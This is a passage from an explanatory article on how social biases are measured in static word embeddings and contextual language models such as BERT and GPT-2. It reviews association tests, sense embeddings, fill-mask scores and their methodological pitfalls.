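| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Two further tests used names from a hiring experiment in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 identical résumés under different names. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. In GloVe, those names were also closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of attribute words.

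The vectors reflected facts as well as attitudes. Across 50 occupations, how strongly an occupation's name was associated with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women in 2015. A strong association between "nurse" and female words may therefore reflect who does the job, a stereotype about who should do it, or both.

### What the results show about people

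The 2017 results show that a large body of web text contains these associations and that a standard program learns them, but they don't show how prejudiced any person is. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the "subjects" in their tests are words. GloVe's effect size therefore depends on how much words vary, while the effect size for people depends on how much participants vary, so the table doesn't show that GloVe's career bias is more than twice as strong as people's.

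The results also do not show how people acquire such associations. Caliskan and Lewis consider the hypothesis that people learn stereotypes partly from patterns in language. They describe a study by Lewis and Gary Lupyan in which 22 of 25 languages linked men with careers and women with home. The strength of the link correlated moderately with speakers' average scores on the human test. But stereotypes also shape what people write, and a third factor could shape both. Caliskan and Lewis therefore call the evidence consistent with the hypothesis but not conclusive.

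Much simpler statistics contain most of the same associations. Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, replaced the cosines with a measure of how often two words occur near each other, adjusted for how common each word is. On 67 million words of web text, nine of the ten associations were statistically significant. The exception, between mental illness and words meaning "temporary", appeared only when they compared the words' neighbours. They interpret such biases as regularities in the language around people, not as personal attitudes, and note that even the human test predicts an individual's behaviour only weakly.

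### One score, several possible patterns

An effect size can be positive when both groups are associated with the same attribute, one more strongly than the other. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) broke the ten results into their parts and found that none of the tests of social bias had two opposite associations, as a positive effect size might suggest. In the age test, for instance, both young and old people's names were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. Young people's names had an average cosine of 0.20 with pleasant words and 0.11 with unpleasant ones, while old people's names had 0.07 and 0.02.

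The career result came mainly from women's names. Men's names were about equally close to career words (0.18) and family words (0.16), but women's were much closer to family (0.23) than to career (0.09). Apsel and Jones found a similar asymmetry in their counts.

Large effect sizes can also come from tiny differences. "Maths" words had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with male words and 0.09 with female words. For "arts" words, the averages were 0.23 and 0.24. These differences of 0.01 produced an effect size of about 1.05, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the original scale.

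### Word lists and word frequency

The choice of attribute words can reverse the measured gender association. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, compared "door" with "curtain". "Door" was more male-associated than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female-associated when they were "man" and "woman". Both effect sizes had the maximum magnitude of 2, and both p-values were 0.

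Those extreme values result from using one word per set. The standard deviation of two scores is always half the difference between them, so the effect size has to be 2 or −2. There are only two ways to divide two words, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Longer lists avoid this problem, but the choice of words can still change the result. Caliskan and Lewis describe a Polish test of gender and science that came out opposite to the stereotype because most of the science words were grammatically feminine. After researchers removed the direction for grammatical gender, the result matched the stereotype.

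Word frequency is a second source of error. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, when vectors reproduce skip-gram's table exactly, a word that favours neither of two attribute words has equal cosines with them only if the attribute words are equally common. More common words have longer vectors. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 4 and a dot product of 2 with each attribute vector. If the attribute vectors have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.125 and 0.100. The difference of 0.025 is larger than those in the maths and arts test. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" are similarly common in most text, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

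In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) adapted a word2vec model to tweets from each of 214 American metropolitan areas and measured how strongly it associated Black names with unpleasantness, relative to White names. The scores correlated at 0.23 with residents' average bias on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), yet areas with higher scores showed less racial resentment in surveys. When the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, the relationship with IAT bias fell to 0.06, and none of the five relationships they tested remained significant.

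Their explanation is that positive words are more common than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so their vectors end up near negative words. This shows that a difference between two places' scores may have nothing to do with attitudes, but it doesn't prove that word frequency also caused the 2017 result on names. Apsel and Jones still found a racial difference after adjusting for word frequency, although such adjustments are unreliable for rare names.

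Bias scores for word vectors also do not reliably predict bias in the applications that use them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) found no consistent relationship between the two.

### The gender direction

A gender direction is a line through the vector space that separates words for men from words for women. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found one in word2vec by subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". They then projected the names of occupations onto it to measure how far each one lies towards the male or female side. These positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the number of crowdworkers who considered an occupation stereotypically male or female. The order of the occupations was similar in word2vec and GloVe, with a correlation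 of 0.81.

Phrase counts would be a poor substitute for word vectors in measuring social bias. "Male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to female words, since it reflects all the words that appear near it.

Merged senses can distort the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred "she" and "he" to "woman" and "man" partly because "man" can also mean humanity, serve as an exclamation, or be a verb, as in "man the station". Another remedy is to average the differences between many pairs of male and female words, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with words for rich and poor.

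Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender association as the inner product of its vector with a gender direction, without dividing by the length of the word's vector. This avoids the frequency problem and allows a comparison with the association in the training text. On average, skip-gram didn't make words more gendered than they were in the text, but it did exaggerate the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse" and for words such as "queen" that are female by definition.

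### How merging changes an association

Suppose that a tenth of a word's uses have a sense whose vector has an inner product of 0.4 with an attribute, such as a gender direction, and that the other uses have an inner product of 0. If the word's vector is the frequency-weighted average of its senses, its inner product with the attribute is

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.04

The merged vector shows an association only a tenth as strong as the biased sense does. It also gives a slight association to the neutral sense, which has none. If half the uses had an inner product of 0.3 and the other half had one of −0.3, the merged vector would show no association.

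Real vectors may dilute a rare sense less than this, because rare senses seem to keep more weight than their frequency alone would give them. With the illustrative weight of 0.77 from the logarithmic formula, the inner product would be 0.31 instead of 0.04.

Cosines can behave differently again, because averaging also shortens the vector. Merging two senses can therefore increase an association they share. Suppose two sense vectors of length 1 are at right angles, and each has a cosine of 0.4 with the attribute. Their average has an inner product of 0.4 with the attribute but a length of only 0.71, so its cosine is 0.57.

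Researchers sometimes deal with ambiguous words by leaving them out. Nikhil Garg and colleagues, whose work Caliskan and Lewis partly reproduce, listed the occupations closest to White Americans' surnames. "Smith" came first, presumably because it is also a common surname. They excluded it from their statistical analysis, along with words such as "conductor", which can mean someone who works on a train or leads an orchestra.

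### Bias in separate sense vectors

Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, tested whether word-level measurements miss biases in individual senses. They used two sets of sense embeddings, LMMS and ARES, which have a separate fixed vector for each WordNet sense. For comparison, they made a word-level vector for each word from the unweighted average of its sense vectors. This keeps both kinds of vector in the same space, so differences in training can't explain the results.

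Zhou and colleagues first adapted the association test to words with several sense vectors. Their version compares every sense of one word with every sense of the other and keeps the highest cosine, on the assumption that two words clarify each other, as "bank" and "river" do. They also used the Word Association Test, which covers only gender. It calculates how masculine or feminine each word is from a network of words that people associate with one another. The score is the correlation between these values and the embedding's gender associations.

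| Test | LMMS, words | LMMS, senses | ARES, words | ARES, senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.63 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.42 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.99 |
| Maths, art | 1.52 | 1.83 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Science, art | 1.38 | 1.66 | 0.92 | 1.44 |
| Physical, mental illness | 0.42 | 0.64 | −0.12 | −0.77 |
| Word Association Test (gender) | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

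The sense vectors had larger effects than the word vectors on every part of the first test but smaller effects on the second. This may be because people gave their associations to whole words, so an average of all the senses may match those associations better.

The first result is weaker evidence of hidden bias than it seems. The tests on flowers and insects and on instruments and weapons don't measure social bias. LMMS and ARES don't cover personal names, so Zhou and colleagues had to omit the tests that use them, including the one on race. The two columns also differ in how they compare words. If two words have four senses each, the sense-level test takes the highest of 16 cosines, while the word-level test has only one. An effect size of 2.00 requires all the flowers to have almost exactly the same association and all the insects to share a different one, which is surprising for lists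 of 25 words each. Taking the maximum may have contributed to these scores.

### Test sentences for "black", "Japanese" and "nurse"

Zhou and colleagues also created a set of test sentences, the Sense-Sensitive Social Bias dataset, by filling hand-written templates with pleasant and unpleasant words. It has three parts:

| Senses compared | Ambiguous words | Templates | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
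| Race and colour | 1 ("black") | 4 | 733 |
| Nationality and language | 16, such as "Japanese" | 4 | 2,304 |
| Occupation and action | 6, such as "nurse" and "engineer" | 1 | 324 |

"Black people are arrogant" counts as a stereotype and "Black people are friendly" as an anti-stereotype. The corresponding sentences for the colour sense of "black" are "The black dress is ugly" and "The black dress is elegant". "He is a talented engineer" and "She is a clumsy engineer" are stereotypes about an occupation, and swapping the pronouns turns them into anti-stereotypes. Sentences such as "She used novel material to engineer the bridge" use "engineer" in its action sense.

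Static vectors don't depend on a sentence, so for LMMS and ARES the researchers used only the words and chose the right sense of each by hand.

| Sense | LMMS, word | LMMS, sense | ARES, word | ARES, sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black", race | 5.36 | 4.64 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| "Black", colour | 5.36 | 1.64 | 5.40 | 4.83 |
| Nationality | 7.78 | 7.01 | 6.94 | 5.75 |
| Language | 7.78 | 8.23 | 6.94 | 7.38 |
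| Occupation (noun) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Action (verb) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The word-level vector for "black" gives the colour and racial senses the same bias score. Separating them in LMMS shows that the racial sense is far more biased, at 4.64 against 1.64 for the colour sense. The gap is much smaller in ARES. The word-level score in LMMS is higher than either sense score, so merging the senses left the overall association visible but hid which sense it belonged to. Merging doesn't necessarily lower the score, because the average also includes any other senses that WordNet lists for "black", and averaging can raise a cosine.

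Results for the other words were mixed. Languages scored higher than nationalities, although bias against a nationality seems the greater concern. Zhou and colleagues note that the two senses are close. The templates may also have affected the results, because "Japanese language is difficult to understand" counts as a stereotype but could be a learner's opinion.

Occupations had more gender bias as nouns than as verbs, but the differences were small. The researchers also measured the six occupations against a gender direction in LMMS. All the noun senses leaned male except "nurse", which leaned strongly female. The verb senses were less gendered, and the sense vectors were generally more biased than the averaged ones.

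The unweighted average limits what these comparisons show about ordinary static embeddings. Zhou and colleagues used it because reliable sense frequencies are available only for text with labelled senses, but it gives an obscure sense the same weight as an everyday one. In the earlier example, equal weights would produce an inner product of 0.2 instead of 0.04. For a word with ten senses, the most common sense would make up only a tenth of the total. A word2vec vector trained on real text would mix the senses differently and could have more or less bias than this average.

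### The same sentences in BERT and SenseBERT

Researchers have since adapted the association test to contextual models, but Zhou and colleagues used the probabilities of whole sentences. They compared BERT with SenseBERT, a version with further training to predict a word's broad WordNet category. For a sentence S of n tokens, the score is

PLL(S) = (1/n) Σ log P(token i | S)

The model receives the complete sentence and estimates the probability of each token. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence has the higher pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), minus 50. It runs from −50 to 50, and 0 means no overall preference. The table also includes CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two collections of stereotyped sentences that don't distinguish senses.

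| Sentences | BERT base | SenseBERT base | BERT large | SenseBERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | −1.66 | 0.99 | −3.58 | 2.45 |
| StereoSet | −1.09 | 8.31 | −1.47 | 6.51 |
| Race | 10.19 | 14.81 | −17.59 | 0.00 |
| Colour | −6.64 | −2.96 | −8.88 | 9.84 |
| Nationality | 5.79 | 15.34 | 4.28 | 8.10 |
| Language | −0.17 | −2.95 | 6.25 | −3.82 |
| Occupation (noun) | 10.42 | 14.06 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
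| Action (verb) | 12.89 | −3.74 | 0.22 | −15.44 |

The smaller BERT gave the stereotype the higher score in about 60 per cent of the pairs about race and 43 per cent of those about colour. Even without sense-specific training, it therefore treated the two uses of "black" differently, which a static word vector can't do.

SenseBERT's scores were at least as far from zero as BERT's in 8 of the 12 comparisons on the new sentences. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model can seem unbiased at the word level and still be biased at the sense level. The clearest possible example is the verb sense in the large models, where BERT scored 0.22 and SenseBERT scored −15.44, but the negative score indicates a preference for anti-stereotypes. The large BERT's strongest score, −17.59 for race, was zero in SenseBERT. Extra training on senses evidently changes these preferences, but not in a consistent direction.

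SenseBERT's probabilities are also suspiciously low. For the two versions of "He/she is a strong nurse", BERT's scores were −0.45 and −0.67, and SenseBERT's were −15.71 and −16.64. Zhou and colleagues interpret SenseBERT's larger gap as a stronger preference. But a model that gave equal probability to each of BERT's 30,000 word pieces would score about −10.3. SenseBERT apparently gave words in its own input a lower probability than a random guess would, so the measure may not suit the model.

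The templates create problems for both models. The race sentences compare adjectives applied to Black people, with no matching sentences about White people. A model that assigned a higher probability to "friendly" than to "arrogant" regardless of group would appear to favour the anti-stereotype. The gender sentences for occupations compare "he" with "she", but cover only six words. Zhou and colleagues warn that the templates reflect American norms, that they leave out positive stereotypes such as the studious Chinese student, and that a low score doesn't make a model safe to use.

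## How bias is measured in contextual models, and whether context raises or lowers it

The 2017 association test needs one vector for each word. A contextual encoder has no single vector for "Latisha" or "career", so a researcher must choose a sentence for every word before calculating cosines. Guo and Caliskan (2020) illustrate how many choices this creates in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*. If a test has four lists of five words, and each word occurs in two sentences, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to pick one vector per word, and each could give a different effect size.

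Testing each word on its own avoids having to choose a context, but isolated words were rare in BERT's training data. Researchers have instead written artificial sentences, used the model's predicted probabilities for missing words, or sampled thousands of real sentences.

### Template sentences

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, applied the formula of the association test to sentences. They put each word into templates with little meaning of their own, which produced sentences such as "This is Katie", "Jamel is here" and "This is evil". They computed one vector for each sentence. For BERT, this was the vector of a marker at the start of the text, and for ELMo it was the average of the word vectors. For comparison, they averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence.

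| Targets and attributes | GloVe average | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European American and African American names, pleasantness | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

All three GloVe effects were statistically significant. ELMo, BERT and GPT (OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-2) had significant effects only for flowers and insects.

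May and colleagues warn against concluding that the newer models were less biased, because their test can detect bias but can't rule it out. Some of the results were also erratic. For BERT, the test linking men with maths and women with arts had a p-value of 0.00001, while the p-value for the nearly identical test for science and arts was 0.14. May and colleagues suggest that the encoders may not treat each word list as a coherent group, or that cosine similarity doesn't suit these vectors.

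The test on flowers and insects is a useful check because the expected result, that flowers are more pleasant, isn't in dispute. When May and colleagues used single words instead of sentences, the effect size was only 0.22 for BERT and −0.03 for ELMo, and neither was significant. A method that misses this association could also miss racial bias, so its failure to detect racial bias is weak evidence that the bias is absent.

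Sentences also allow tests of stereotypes that are hard to express in single words. In one psychological experiment, people found women who had clearly succeeded in a typically male job less likable than equally successful men. If the women's success was ambiguous, people judged them less competent. May and colleagues imitated this with sentences such as "Katie is an engineer with superior technical skills". After they corrected for the number of tests, these sentences gave no significant results, and the only ones that did were plain templates that linked women's names with incompetence without mentioning engineering.

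### The word's own vector

A sentence vector mixes a name with the rest of its template. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, therefore used the same kind of sentence but took the vector at the name or attribute word. This change can reverse a result, as it did for the smaller version of BERT, where the effect size for associating men with career and women with family was −0.74 with sentence vectors and 0.67 with word vectors.

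The 92 tests run on each contextual model used isolated words, whole sentences and words within sentences. The table shows the percentage of tests that found a significant stereotype.

| Subject of test | GloVe | ELMo | BERT (smaller) | BERT (larger) | GPT-2 (smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73 | 3 | 32 | 12 | 24 |
| Race | 60 | 10 | 58 | 58 | 42 |
| Race and gender together | 29 | 10 | 71 | 38 | 29 |
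| All tests | 58 | 8 | 48 | 33 | 32 |

On the gender tests, contextual models look much less biased than GloVe. On the race tests, both versions of BERT look about as biased as GloVe. In the tests that combine race and gender, most of which involve Black women, the smaller BERT shows significant bias more than twice as often as GloVe. But the share of significant results is a crude measure, because significance depends partly on the length of the word lists. GloVe was also run on only 60 of the tests, since its vector for a word doesn't change when the word appears in a sentence.

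Results from another method also suggest that studying gender or race alone is not enough. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, used representational similarity analysis, which compares whole patterns of similarity among words, and found biases against Black women in both GloVe and BERT.

Sentence vectors and word vectors each miss some biases that the other detects. Tan and Celis found a significant result with at least one of them in 93 cases. Both gave significant results in 35 of these cases, only the word vector in 34, and only the sentence vector in 24.

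Implementation details may matter as much as the choice of vector. On the sentence version of the career test, Tan and Celis got the same scores as May and colleagues for GloVe (1.74) and ELMo (−0.38). But they got −0.57 for the larger BERT, compared with May and colleagues' 0.08, and 1.04 for GPT, compared with 0.35. Both papers name the same models and use the same test, so the differences presumably come from how the software extracted the vectors.

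### The probability of a missing word

BERT learned to fill in blanks, so researchers can measure its associations without using cosines at all. A simple test would compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" in "___ is a programmer". But BERT might prefer "he" in almost any sentence, because men appear more often in its training text. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, correct for this by also hiding the occupation:

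association(he, programmer) = log [ P(he in "___ is a programmer") / P(he in "___ is a ___") ]

The bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she".

Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.1 when the sentence mentions a programmer, and 0.4 and 0.2 when the occupation is blank. The score is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.1/0.2) = 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10. "He" is twice as likely as "she" when the occupation is blank and six times as likely with "programmer", and the score is the log of that threefold increase. If "nurse" gave both pronouns a probability of 0.3, BERT would appear neutral without the correction, but the score would be −0.69 because "nurse" removed the usual preference for "he".

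Kurita and colleagues tested BERT for five of the 2017 associations, using both the cosine test and their own score. All five were significant by their score, and none were by the cosine test.

| Association | Cosine test | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Race, pleasantness | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Gender, career and family | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Gender, maths and arts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
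| Gender, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Comparing the two methods by significance alone overstates how much they differ. For race, the cosine test had the larger effect size. It probably missed significance because only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. Ten names can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so a p-value below 0.01 requires a nearly perfect separation. GloVe's result for race wasn't significant with the shortened list either. The probability test avoided this problem by replacing the names with "black" and "white" and shuffling the attribute words instead.

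The correction may also be incomplete. Kurita and colleagues found that 80 per cent of positive character traits were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she", as were 79 per cent of negative ones. A sentence with two blanks is probably an imperfect measure of the model's general preference for "he", although BERT could instead associate men with nearly every trait, good or bad.

Bao (2024), in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)*, extended this approach to 12 BERT variants. One set of sentences took the form "The ___ works as a nurse", with "man" and "woman" as the options. Averaged over all the models and four wordings, the scores for 50 occupations correlated at 0.74 with the percentage of male workers. A similar measure based on GloVe correlated more strongly, at 0.89. For 3,644 first names, the two methods predicted how many of the people with each name were male about equally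 well (0.78 and 0.77).

The 12 models often disagreed. For occupations, the reliability of a single model's scores was only 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the reliability of the average over all 12 was 0.82. Averaging produces this increase by cancelling out the models' individual peculiarities:

12 × 0.28 / (1 + 11 × 0.28) = 0.82

The average may therefore be a good guide to associations in English text, but scores could differ a lot between BERT variants.

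Whole sentences can also specify how a person relates to a group, which a cosine between two words can't. With the options "like" and "dislike" in "I ___ Lakisha", the effect size was 0.49 in favour of European American names. With "notice" and "ignore", it was −0.54, so the models were relatively more likely to choose "notice" for African American names. In all four of Bao's attitude tests, the effects for liking were smaller than those in GloVe, but a preference between two verbs isn't on the same scale as a difference between cosines.

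### Thousands of natural sentences

Templates are artificial, and BERT's training text contained few sentences like "This is Katie". Guo and Caliskan instead took sentences from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. For each association, they picked one sentence at random for every word, computed the vectors and calculated the usual effect size. They repeated this 10,000 times, then combined the results into a weighted average:

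combined effect = Σ v_i d_i / Σ v_i, where v_i = 1 / (V_i + σ²)

Here d_i is the effect size in sample i, V_i is an estimate of that sample's own variance, and σ² is the variance between samples. The method yields a distribution as well as an average, so it can show that a model is strongly biased in some contexts and unbiased in others.

The table shows some of their results beside Caliskan and colleagues' 2017 scores for GloVe.

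| Targets and attributes | GloVe | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.53 | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European American and African American names, pleasantness | 1.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.81 | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
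| Science and arts, male and female words | 1.24 | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasantness | 1.21 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.07 | −0.16 |

Across the ten associations and four models, 39 of the 40 contextual scores are lower than GloVe's. Guo and Caliskan also found the largest effects in tests of Mexican American and African American women's names. For example, ELMo's score for stereotypes specific to Mexican American women was 1.51.

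They suggest that some models may have scored lower because their word vectors depend more on context. ELMo had the most bias, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh's 2019 measurements had found ELMo the least context-dependent and GPT-2 the most, with BERT in between. They reason that a word's vector retains less of any general stereotype when it adapts closely to each sentence.

In a model whose word vectors vary with context, the effect size would fall even if the average stereotype stayed the same. Suppose men's names are, on average, 0.10 closer to career words than women's names are, and names of the same gender vary with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation over all the names is √(0.03² + 0.05²) = 0.058, so the effect size is 0.10/0.058, or 1.71. Now suppose picking one random sentence per name adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.06. The average difference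 is still 0.10, but the overall standard deviation rises to 0.084 and the effect size falls to about 1.20. Any variation between contexts, including variation in grammar or topic, can lower the score this way.

The models also differed in ways unrelated to context. Guo and Caliskan used the top layer of BERT, GPT and GPT-2 but added together all of ELMo's layers, including the one that ignores context. The models had learned from different text, and the researchers lacked the resources to retrain them all on the same text. The ranking also varies between studies. ELMo had the most bias in this study but by far the fewest significant results in Tan and Celis's.

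Nearly all the p-values are tiny, but they don't justify much confidence. BERT's effect of 0.02 for one pair of name lists has a p-value below 0.0000001 because the calculation treats 10,000 samples of the same few names as separate studies. More samples make the average over sentences more precise but add no new names. The scores also depend on which sentences are used. BERT's score for career and family was 0.92 with freely sampled sentences and 0.41 with a set shared by all four models.

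### Large numbers that mask bias in GPT-2

GPT-2's score of −0.27 for instruments and weapons more plausibly reflects a fault in the measurement than a stronger association of pleasantness with weapons than with musical instruments. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that 8 of the 768 numbers in a vector from GPT-2's top layer made up more than 80 per cent of its length. These are rogue dimensions of the kind described earlier.

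Wolfe and Caliskan reduced their influence by subtracting the mean vector **m** and removing the eight directions **u**₁ to **u**₈ along which the vectors varied most:

new **v** = (**v** − **m**) − Σ_k [(**v** − **m**) · **u**_k] **u**_k

For 399 words, each placed in the sentence "This is ___", removing certain directions from GPT-2's representations raised the correlation between the words' associations in the model and human ratings of their pleasantness from 0.32 to 0.76. The removal also made results on 8 of the 10 standard association tests more consistent with human stereotypes. The removed directions seem to help GPT-2 keep track of grammar when it predicts the next word, but they had masked its social biases and ordinary word meanings.

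Guo and Caliskan's study used the same layer without this correction, so GPT-2's low scores there are weak evidence of low bias. Corrected results are also uncertain, because some effects, especially for names, depend on how many directions the correction removes.

Layers also differ in how much of the surrounding text they mix into a word's vector. Wolfe and Caliskan put unpleasant words into pleasant sentences, such as "It is very pleasant to think of ___", and pleasant words into unpleasant ones. In GPT-2's eighth layer, the mismatch barely changed how well the vectors matched people's ratings of the words. In the eleventh, the correlation with those ratings was 0.55 for words in mismatched sentences and 0.76 for words in neutral ones. A bias score from a high layer may reflect attitudes in the sentences as well as associations with the word.

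### Contradictory scores for the same vectors

Bommasani and colleagues applied several published measures of bias to the averaged vectors described earlier and got contradictory results. The table shows two of the measures for gender and occupations.

| Vectors | Difference between closeness to male and to female words | Average closeness to all gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.075 | 0.240 |
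| GloVe | 0.074 | 0.196 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.031 | 0.319 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 0.046 | 0.234 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.018 | 0.646 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 0.008 | 0.855 |

Every contextual model in the table is less biased than word2vec and GloVe by the difference measure. RoBERTa is the least biased model by that measure but the most biased by average closeness.

Anisotropy probably explains much of this conflict. Suppose that an occupation has a cosine of 0.20 with male words and 0.10 with female words, so the difference is 0.10 and the average is 0.15. If anisotropy confines all the vectors to a narrow cone, the cosines might instead be 0.86 and 0.85, which lowers the difference to 0.01 and raises the average to 0.855. The average can be high even when an occupation is equally close to both genders, so it is a doubtful measure of bias in crowded vectors. The difference can also mislead,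 because crowding shrinks real differences.

The measures also gave different results for which layers of BERT were the most biased. On one measure, bias rose until the second-last layer. On another, it was highest near the bottom and top, and on a third it barely changed across layers. The results also did not depend on the training text alone. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT learned from the same text, yet the larger version was more biased than the smaller on one measure and less biased on another.

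### Does context raise or lower bias?

Published comparisons don't show that context generally raises or lowers bias, and even a single study of one model can produce evidence for both. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, ran ELMo on about 465,000 lines of English news and compared the results with those published for word2vec.

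| Measure | word2vec | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Average closeness of occupations to the gender direction | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy of sorting male- and female-associated words into two clusters | 99.9% | 70.1% |
| Correlation between an occupation's bias and the stereotypes of its nearest neighbours | 0.77 | 0.89 |

ELMo looks less biased when measured by closeness and clustering, but more biased when measured by neighbours. For example, "nanny" may be less far along the line from "he" to "she" but still have other stereotypically female occupations as neighbours.

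The two results in ELMo's favour have other possible explanations. When measuring closeness to the gender direction, Basta and colleagues left out sentences containing both an occupation and a gendered word such as "she". This isolates the occupation, but word2vec's training had no such filter. For the clustering test, they used 1,000 words that an earlier study had chosen for their extreme positions on a gender direction in static vectors. Static vectors would therefore separate those words well, and almost any other model would do worse. Each ELMo vector also came from one random sentence, which adds variation unrelated to gender.

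A study's answer can also depend on whether it measures the average bias over a word's uses or the bias in each use. Take a fixed gender direction **g** and the vectors **v**₁ to **v**ₙ for n uses of a word, with mean **v̄**. Then

(1/n) Σ_k **v**_k · **g** = **v̄** · **g**

The average association over all uses equals the association of the averaged vector. Context by this measure neither raises nor lowers bias relative to a static reduction of the same model. It only spreads the bias unevenly over the uses. But if researchers ignore the sign of each association, then

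(1/n) Σ_k |**v**_k · **g**| ≥ |**v̄** · **g**|

and measuring individual uses can only give an equal or higher score. If "nurse" had an association of 0.3 with women in half its uses and 0.1 with men in the other half, the averaged vector would show 0.1, while the average size over individual uses would be 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the association test does, can lower the score instead. The same vectors can therefore seem to show that context raises bias, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

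In a fair comparison, researchers would train a static model and a contextual encoder on the same text and test both on the same words. They would draw the encoder's sentences from that text and correct both sets of vectors for dominant dimensions. They would then compare the static vectors, the averages of the encoder's vectors, and the encoder's vectors for individual uses. A gap between the static vectors and the averages would reflect the type of model and its training, while a gap between the averages and the individual uses would reflect context. They would also repeat the training from several random starts, report every layer, and include tests with undisputed answers, such as the one comparing flowers and insects. None of the comparisons above did all of this.

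Existing studies give good evidence that contextual models learn many of the same stereotypes as static ones. Fill-in-the-blank tests detect these stereotypes without using cosines, and the stereotypes often become clearer in GPT-2 after researchers remove irrelevant directions. The lower bias scores from 2019 to 2022 are much weaker evidence that contextual models are less biased.

### Do the scores predict behaviour?

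People mostly use contextual models to perform tasks, so a bias score is more useful if it predicts what a model does. Kurita and colleagues tested this on pronoun resolution, in which a program decides whether a pronoun refers to one of two people or to neither. Their program, built on BERT's vectors, gave an average probability of 13.9 per cent that a female pronoun referred to neither person, compared with 11.5 per cent for a male one, although the training examples were roughly balanced. The program was also more likely to leave female pronouns unmatched in texts about topics that BERT associated with men, but the correlation was only 0.21, so the bias score explained about 4 per cent of the variation.

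*Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) studied a similar task with ELMo. According to Kurita and colleagues, it found that the program was less accurate for women than for men in certain occupations. Such results show that bias in a model can accompany biased behaviour, but they don't show that a model with a higher bias score behaves worse than one with a lower score.

Yang Trista Cao and colleagues compared 19 contextual models in 2022 and found that bias scores didn't reliably correlate with unfairness in the tasks built on the models, even after they tried to match the kinds of bias that the two sets of tests covered. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found a similar lack of reliable correlation with static embeddings.

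Newer models make vector-based tests harder to run and interpret. Companies often keep the internal vectors of their chatbots private. Even when vectors are available, they can be crowded enough to distort an association test, as in GPT-2.

Researchers have therefore turned to tests that need only a model's answers. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to match words with names or groups, as people do in the Implicit Association Test, and to make decisions involving two people from different groups. Eight models trained to avoid open prejudice still showed widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The 2024 preprint reported that the word-matching scores correlated with bias in embeddings but predicted the models' decisions better than the embeddings did. Word matching is closer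 to decision-making than the cosine similarity of embeddings is, because both tasks require the model to read a prompt and choose an answer.

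## Whether surrounding words override a learned stereotype

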